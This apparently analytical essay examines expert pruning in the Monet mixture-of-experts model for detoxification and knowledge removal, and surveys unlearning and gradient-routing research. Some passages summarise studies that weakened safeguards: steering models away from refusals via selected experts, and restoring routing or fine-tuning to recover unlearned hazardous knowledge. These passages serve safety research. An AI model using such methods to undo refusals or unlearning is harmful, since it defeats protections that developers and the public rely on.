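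| Threshold | Experts pruned | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.795 | 0.926 | 0.08 | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.767 | 0.909 | 0.07 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.657 | 0.768 | 0.08 | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.552 | 0.564 | 0.05 | 0.467 |

The toxicity probabilities in the table probably understate how much the toxicity of a typical continuation fell, because they measure the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, the probability of 0.926 before pruning would mean that about 10% of single continuations were toxic. The figure would be 5.7% after pruning 4.1% of experts and 3.3% after pruning 14.4%. These are rough estimates, since real prompts differ in risk.

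The pruned model is still far from safe on these prompts. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 had a toxicity probability of 31% on the hard prompts with an ordinary instruction to continue the text. Monet's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was already fairly low, at 8% compared with 26 to 31% for three GPT-3 models, probably because the model was trained on educational web pages.

The second test uses ToxiGen, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups that Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated with GPT-3. Half the statements are hateful and half benign, and 98.2% contain no swear words or slurs. Park and colleagues used 31,000 prompts from the set. Monet generated one 30-token continuation for each, always choosing the most likely next token, and a classifier associated with the dataset scored the continuations.

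| Threshold | Experts pruned | Score after neutral prompts | Score after hateful prompts | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.035 | 0.642 | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.033 | 0.643 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 0.028 | 0.504 | 0.473 |
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 0.027 | 0.430 | 0.455 |

The same thresholds removed different shares of experts in the two tests, so the researchers must have calculated the correlations separately for each.

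### Is there no loss of performance?

The paper's abstract describes toxicity mitigation "without degrading general performance". For RealToxicityPrompts, the paper makes this claim only for pruning up to 4.1% of experts, and the average scores support it. The individual benchmark scores suggest a very small decline. Five of the eight fell by 0.002 to 0.004 and two stayed the same. The OpenBookQA score rose by 0.008, or four of its 500 questions, which kept the average at 0.478.

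At the lowest threshold, the model's average scores fall to 0.467 and 0.455, losing about 7% and 15% of its margin over guessing. The smaller loss is nearly twice the 0.006 gap between this model and its dense counterpart. With 15.0% of its experts pruned for ToxiGen, the 1.4B model scores about the same as the unpruned 850M model, which averages 0.453. Its HellaSwag score falls from 0.529 to 0.481.

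Park and colleagues call the loss on ToxiGen "minimal". That is fair for a threshold of 0.1, where the average fell by 0.005 and the score after hateful prompts fell by 0.138, but too generous for 0.05.

These benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so they are also a poor measure of the quality of the text the model writes. A model that rambles or changes the subject will also write fewer insults. Gehman and colleagues checked the perplexity of their detoxified models for this reason, and the same check on pruned Monet models would show how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from less coherent text.

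### Idiots, idolatry and disease

The appendix lists the tokens to which each of the four toxic experts responds most strongly:

- Expert 3,400 responds to "id". In 16 of 18 examples the word is "idiot" or a relative such as "idiocy", and in the other two it is "idolatries" and "idolatrous".
- Expert 183,238 responds to "dam", nearly always in "damn" or "damned". Most of the 21 examples are friendly or merely emphatic, such as "feels so damn good".
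- Expert 151,489 responds to asterisks, dashes and other marks that censor a swear word. Three of its 18 examples are harmless interruptions, including a stray exclamation mark in the middle of "the".
- Expert 238,952 responds to words such as "diseases", "infections" and "cancers", largely in health advice and advertisements for remedies.

The disease expert has a correlation of 0.34, slightly higher than the censored-swearing expert's. Nothing on the list suggests that the disease expert is toxic. The prompts may often mention disease in insults, or the expert may also respond more weakly to something offensive that isn't on the list. Either way, pruning it could affect medical text. Retesting the model on the health exams would help check this, but the paper reports only an overall MMLU score after toxic pruning.

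Three of these experts are easy to connect with offensive language, but they may do little to cause it. An expert that responds to "id" can help complete "idiot", but it becomes active too late to affect the choice of "id" itself. Experts that lead the model to start an insult would have to be active earlier, for example on "an" in "you're an". Their correlation with toxic text could be much lower, since "an" is harmless and appears in all kinds of text.

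The results are consistent with this. All four experts have correlations above the highest threshold, so the researchers pruned them in every setting. Yet pruning at that threshold lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.926 to 0.909, and the ToxiGen score didn't fall. Nearly all the reduction came from experts with correlations between 0.05 and 0.2, and the paper shows no examples of those.

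### Offensive words or hostile intent?

Pruning might remove only offensive vocabulary, or it might also make the text less hostile. The Perspective API is poorly suited to telling these effects apart. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too much on swear words and slurs, overrate texts that mention minorities, and miss subtler abuse. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, the API's scores correlated at 0.65 with the researchers' judgements.

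The paper prints five prompts with continuations at each threshold. One prompt begins an account of an assault. The original model continues with a crude sexual word and scores 0.86. At a threshold of 0.2, the crude word is gone, but the attacker now kicks the victim in the back and stomps on him, and the score is 0.51. At 0.05, the attacker grabs him by the collar and sends him away on foot. In another example, a list of insults keeps "coward" and "traitor" at 0.2 but replaces the swearing with "thief" and "liar", and at 0.05 the insults disappear. In these cases, light pruning seems to have changed the words, while heavier pruning also changed the meaning. Five examples can't establish a pattern, though, especially since the model chose its words partly at random.

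An experiment on GPT-2 is better evidence that heavier pruning affects more than vocabulary. Gehman and colleagues blocked the model from writing any word on a list of profanity and slurs. Its toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 0.88 to 0.81, whereas pruning 14.4% of Monet's experts lowered Monet's by 0.36. The models and prompts differ, but if pruning worked like a word filter, its effect would probably be much smaller.

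The ToxiGen results support the same conclusion, since the dataset's hateful prompts rarely contain words that a filter would block. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that classifiers often wrongly label mentions of minorities as hate, so the score could also fall if the pruned model stopped naming the group. But neutral prompts about the same groups score 0.035 before pruning, which suggests that mentions alone don't raise this classifier's score much.

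The ToxiGen experts were chosen separately, so their effect doesn't show that pruning the experts chosen on RealToxicityPrompts would also reduce politely worded hatred. Pruning the experts chosen on one dataset and testing the model on the other would show whether the two kinds of toxicity have a common cause in the model. If pruning the RealToxicityPrompts experts barely changed the ToxiGen score, those experts would mostly concern offensive language.

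### Would random experts do?

Like the subject experiment, this one has no control that removes random experts with the same total routing weight. A control matters more here because, at the lowest threshold, the researchers removed about 226,000 of the model's 1.57 million expert numbers, nearly twice as many as for history. Removing that many random experts might also make the model less likely to continue an insult, just by making its predictions less precise.

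*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a study of ordinary mixtures of experts, shows why comparing chosen experts with random ones is useful. It looked for "safety experts" that the router selects more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and used them to find directions for steering a model away from refusing requests. These experts worked significantly better than randomly chosen ones in only one model, so an expert's association with a kind of text was a poor guide to how useful it was for changing behaviour.

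The association can even be misleading. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026), suppressing a few experts associated with *benign* prompts made the model refuse less often. The study also found that no single small set of experts controlled refusal. Both studies concern refusals rather than toxic language, and the models they examine have far larger experts than Monet's.

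Experts could also be chosen by what happens when their routing changes. In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict how routing affects behaviour, then used it to optimise a sparse mask that makes some experts more likely to be selected and others less likely. This improved results on three safety objectives in seven mixtures of experts. Park and colleagues describe their selection criteria for Monet as "basic and minimal", and an approach like the one in *MASCing* could find the experts that start an insult as well as those that finish it. The optimisation would be much larger for Monet, which has 1.57 million expert numbers.

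### Other ways to detoxify a model

Park and colleagues don't compare pruning with any other method of reducing toxicity, but results for GPT-2 allow a rough comparison. In Gehman and colleagues' tests, further training on non-toxic web text lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts by 33%, from 0.88 to 0.59. Pruning Monet lowered it by 17% at the middle threshold and 39% at the lowest. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations while it writes, reached 0.49, but this figure is artificially low because the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. PPLM also took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for the unmodified model.

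Another method, DExperts, uses two additional language models, one fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and one on toxic comments. (These "experts" are whole models.) The probability of each next token becomes

$$P \propto P_{\text{base}} \left(\frac{P_{\text{non-toxic}}}{P_{\text{toxic}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, a word that is four times as likely under the toxic model as under the non-toxic model has its original probability divided by eight, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) found that with this method no continuation from RealToxicityPrompts reached a toxicity score of 0.5, and 98.5% of those from ToxiGen stayed below it. Each continuation took about ten times as long to generate.

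These figures look much better than Monet's, but they come from one continuation per prompt. Even if every continuation had only a 1.5% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be about 0.31. A fair comparison would apply DExperts, a word filter and expert pruning to the same Monet model, and plot toxicity against benchmark scores with each method at several strengths.

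The tests also don't cover longer texts, since Monet's continuations are only 20 or 30 tokens, about one sentence. If each stretch of 20 tokens had the estimated 3.3% risk, a 200-token text would contain a toxic passage about 28% of the time, compared with 65% for the unpruned model. The real risk could be lower if the text moves away from the prompt, or higher if one insult leads to another.

New tests will need a different way to score toxicity because the Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help users switch to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines how the closure affects research that depends on the API. Anyone who repeats Monet's first test with another classifier will also have to rescore the unpruned model, because the published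 0.926 would no longer be a valid baseline. The choice of experts to prune may also change, since it depends on toxicity scores.

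## Whether pruning experts removes the knowledge

Pruning experts makes Monet worse at biology, nearly unable to write Python and less likely to produce insults. It doesn't delete any weights, and most of the model's knowledge of a subject may remain, although Park and colleagues describe pruning as a way to "directly resect the internal knowledge" of a language model.

### What stays in the model

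Pruning an average academic subject switches off about 5,900 experts in each routing group, so a piece loses on average about 12 of its 512 pairings. Even if the pruned experts were concentrated on a few pieces, at most 11 of a layer's 1,024 pieces would go entirely out of use. For history, the subject with the most experts, the limit is 48.

These counts measure what remains stored, not how much the pruning affects the model. The 12 pairings that a piece loses might be the ones that matter most on biology questions, but the weights behind them remain because the other 500 pairings use them.

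The edit is a list of experts whose scores the program sets to zero. With one bit for each of the 1,572,864 expert numbers, the list takes up about 200 kilobytes, compared with 2.9 gigabytes for the weights. Anyone who can run the model without the list gets the exact original model, so pruning gives no protection once the weights are public. A company that runs the model on its own servers could still use pruning to decide which users get which subjects, and the edit's reversibility helps there.

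Pruning also leaves everything outside the experts unchanged. Attention, the routers and the tables that convert tokens to vectors make up 43% of the 1.4B model's parameters. The generalist experts also stay active. The routers still compute scores for the biology experts before the program discards those scores, so they would still indicate that a question is about biology.

Making the removal permanent is hard because deleting a piece disables all 512 experts that use it. Distilling Monet into a PEER model might help, because one could then delete an expert's weights without damaging other experts. However, the knowledge might still exist elsewhere in the model.

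### Three meanings of "removed"

To say that a model has lost some knowledge can mean any of these:

1. **Lost performance:** the model no longer shows the ability in an ordinary test.
2. **Resistance to relearning:** the model can't easily regain the ability through further training.
3. **Absence:** the weights no longer contain the information, so the model behaves like one that never trained on it.

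Monet's experiments measure only how pruning experts affects the model's performance. Pruning does not erase the knowledge from the model, since restoring the pruned experts' scores restores the ability. It is still an open question whether a pruned model resists relearning the knowledge while the list of pruned experts stays in force, for example when a company lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers.

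A model can lose all of its performance through unlearning and still be able to recover it. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's score from 78.9 to 0. Special prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples and compressing the weights all failed to restore the knowledge, but a short period of further training raised the score to 78.2.

But a model can lack knowledge of a topic without scoring zero on it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories that left out some topics. They measured each model by its "compute ratio", the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well. The models still reached 0.78 on the missing topics, because most of what helps to predict a story isn't specific to its topic.

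After pruning, the 1.4B model scored slightly below random guessing in chemistry. A model never trained on chemistry texts might score higher, using what it had learned from physics or medicine. The right comparison for a pruned Monet is therefore a Monet trained without the subject, rather than random guessing.

A model can appear to lack knowledge of a subject just because it gives the subject's vocabulary extremely low probabilities. To check for this, before measuring, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained an adjustment that shifts the model's output scores for different tokens (*Beyond Data Filtering*). The same check would suit CodeMonet. If such an adjustment restored much of its Python score, pruning would mainly have suppressed Python's notation.

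### How quickly knowledge comes back

Shilov and colleagues also measured how quickly models relearn a removed subject. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They trained one model on everything and then applied RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on the unwanted subject. They trained another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. They then fine-tuned both on an equal mix of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 50 steps (13 million tokens of biology) for the RMU model and 350 steps (92 million tokens) for the filtered model.

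In the children's story experiment, an unlearning method called MaxEnt lowered the compute ratio on the unwanted topics to 0.84, but 75 steps of fine-tuning on those topics brought it back to 0.98. The filtered models' ratio rose only from 0.78 to 0.87. Both studies found that unlearned models regain a subject faster or more completely than models that never trained on it.

Further training can bring back removed knowledge even when the new data doesn't contain the removed material. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the unwanted questions to below 0.4, where guessing would give 0.35. One pass of training on similar but different data raised it above 0.45. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that harmless data can bring back forgotten content. A survey, *SoK* (2025),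 concludes that unlearning methods based on gradient ascent, which train a model to predict the unwanted text badly, "suppress rather than erase" what the model has learned.

Removed knowledge does not always return after fine-tuning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a tenth of the removed text and measured the shortest prompt that would extract the rest of an answer. With the best combination of methods, the model stayed close on this measure to one that had never trained on the text.

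A model can also relearn slowly because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model after attempts to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Versions with extensive general damage regained little because they no longer worked properly on anything. A relearning test for Monet would therefore also have to track its general performance.

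Nobody appears to have published such a test on the released Monet checkpoints. The results for other methods don't transfer directly, because those methods change weights and pruning doesn't. But Monet's design gives a reason to expect fast relearning. Every pruned expert shares a piece with 1,022 others, most of which remain available. In HD, 511 of these compute the same hidden values as the pruned expert, so fine-tuning might only need to adjust the routers to give more weight to a suitable one. Relearning would be harder if the routers were frozen, as they were when Park and colleagues trained the chat model.

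Lua would be a good subject for the test because CodeMonet's training data is sorted by programming language, so it would be easy to train a second CodeMonet without the Lua files. One could then fine-tune the pruned model and the second model on the same Lua code, keeping the pruned experts disabled, and compare how quickly their scores rise. If the pruned model improved much faster, it must have kept a lot of what it had learned from Lua.

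### Deciding in advance where a subject goes

A third model from Shilov and colleagues also took 350 steps to relearn biology, even though it had trained on the biology articles. They had reserved a small part of the network for biology and deleted that part after training.

This approach comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024). Training normally lets every text update all the weights. Gradient routing masks some of the updates according to a label on the text, and so controls which part of the network learns from it. Shilov and colleagues' version, SGTM, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons in each block for biology:

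1. On text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights learn.
2. On some of the other text, the reserved weights are set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. On the remaining text, all weights learn as usual.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The model needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same general performance. Its slightly worse general performance may explain some of its resistance to relearning. In a comparison that adjusted for this difference, the later stages of its relearning resembled those of a model trained without the articles labelled as biology.

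The labels don't have to be complete. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to confine Spanish to reserved weights but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted those weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the labelled examples have concentrated Spanish in the reserved weights, the unlabelled ones mostly update those weights too. Monet relies on a similar tendency to specialise but has no labels to start it.

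Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is a large core that is always active, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. Text on virology always trains the virology module, but it updates the core only some of the time. This limits how much virology the core learns. In the story experiment, deleting modules and then fine-tuning gave a compute ratio of 0.86, about the same as for the filtered models.

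Roland and colleagues also trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules from this one model gave results close to those of five separately filtered models. With only half of the data labeled, GRAM reached 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering reached 0.85 because the filtered models had learned from all the unlabeled data. GRAM's removal still worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in production models.

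*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. A monitor flags attempts that contain unwanted behaviour, and flagged attempts can't update the part of the model that the researchers intend to keep.

All of these methods need someone to choose the subjects before training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used units small enough that the choice can be made after training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and 8,000 others, from which each article is assigned 100 at random. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons, and facts from a single article collect in the neurons assigned to it. Disabling an article's assigned neurons removed most of the facts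 unique to that article and left related facts intact, much as retraining without the article did.

The design, called NULLs, reuses its parts even more heavily than Monet does. Each neuron in the pool belongs to about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only 1.25 of their 100 neurons on average. Permanently setting an article's neurons to zero therefore hardly affects any other single article. Monet's experts can't be removed this way because each has only two pieces, both heavily shared.

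| Method | What determines where knowledge goes | When one chooses what to remove | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Routers that learn along with the model | After training | Sets routing scores to zero |
| SGTM | A subject label on each text | Before training | Sets reserved weights to zero |
| GRAM | Subject labels, with one module per subject | Subjects before training, combinations afterwards | Deletes modules |
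| NULLs | A random selection of neurons for each source | After training, from the existing sources | Withholds the selection or sets its neurons to zero |

Monet's approach is the most flexible of these because the subjects to remove, such as biology or Lua, can be chosen after training. But nothing in Monet's training keeps biology out of the generalist experts or the attention layers. Roland and colleagues argue that the specialisation that emerges in learned routers doesn't separate subjects reliably. Their evidence comes from ordinary mixtures of experts, and Monet's results are better, but labelling experts after training can only find whatever separation happened to arise.

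One could combine the two approaches by reserving a dozen pieces in each of Monet's sets for virology and using gradient routing to confine virology texts to them. One could then delete the reserved pieces outright, which would remove about 2% of the expert weights.

### Unlearning in other mixtures of experts

Most unlearning methods change a finished model's weights, and in a mixture of experts they can fail in a way that resembles Monet's pruning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GRIP* that training a model to forget tends to change the router more readily than the experts. The router learns to send the unwanted questions to other experts, while the experts that can answer them keep some of their knowledge.

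To show this, they made an unlearned model use the experts its original router would have chosen. Its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions rose from 26%, about the level of guessing, to 37%. The equivalent attack on a pruned Monet would restore the routing scores and recover everything.

GRIP restricts how the router can change. Let $\theta_j$ be the router's vector for expert $j$. For every token vector $x$ from text that the model should still handle, if the router originally chose expert $j$ for it, the change in $\theta_j$ has to satisfy

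$$\Delta\theta_j^T x = 0,$$

so the expert's score on that token stays the same. Other experts' scores may change, but not enough to alter which experts the router selects. Because rerouting is no longer an easy way out, training has to change the experts themselves. With this restriction, the attack raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. An earlier method, SEUF, changes only the single most relevant expert and discourages rerouting with a penalty. The attack raised its accuracy from 25% to 33%, which suggests that several experts held the knowledge.

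In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to limit the damage that unlearning does to a model's knowledge of other subjects. Text the model should forget often activates a few experts much more than text it should remember does, so ordinary training trains those experts too little on the text to be remembered. Their method gives more weight to the remembered tokens that do activate those experts.

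With such methods, pruning Monet would actually change its weights, but it would also change every expert that shares a piece with the pruned ones. Freezing the routers wouldn't necessarily protect the remaining subjects. When Zhu and colleagues froze a router's weights, its expert selections still shifted because the token vectors reaching it had changed. Accuracy on the material to be kept was 32%, compared with 65% under GRIP.

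### Turning an expert up

If switching an expert off removes a concept, strengthening it might make the model write about that concept. The routers make it hard to strengthen one expert alone. In the earlier example of a head with four active experts, doubling the score of piece 2 raises expert (2, 1) from 0.48 to 0.96, but also raises expert (2, 3) from 0.32 to 0.64.

One can get around this by reversing the subtraction that removes a single expert, and adding a multiple of the chosen expert's output to the layer's output,

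$$y' = y + \alpha E_{ij}(x).$$

One would do this in all four layers of the routing group.

A harder problem is that an expert's output depends on the token it receives. If the token vector activates none of the expert's hidden neurons, the squared ReLU sets them all to zero, and in HD the expert then adds only its output bias. Strengthening the expert for US states in the middle of a recipe might therefore add nothing about states. Training also gives little reason to expect a pair of pieces to produce sensible output on tokens that the routers would never have sent to it.

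Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream would avoid this. The vector could be the expert's average output over the tokens that normally activate it, used much as people steer models with the direction of an SAE feature. In Oldfield and colleagues' GPT-2 model, steering with expert vectors worked for only some experts. GRAM's modules are easier to adjust because each was trained as a unit on its subject. Gradually raising a module's weight from zero to one restored the model's knowledge of its subject and left general performance unchanged.

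Nobody appears to have published a steering test on the released Monet models, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they only tried removal. A first test could add the average output of expert 73,329 to prompts such as "She grew up in" and count how often the model continues with the name of a US state. Repeating the test with other experts that share one of expert 73,329's two pieces would show whether the effect comes from that piece alone or from the pair.
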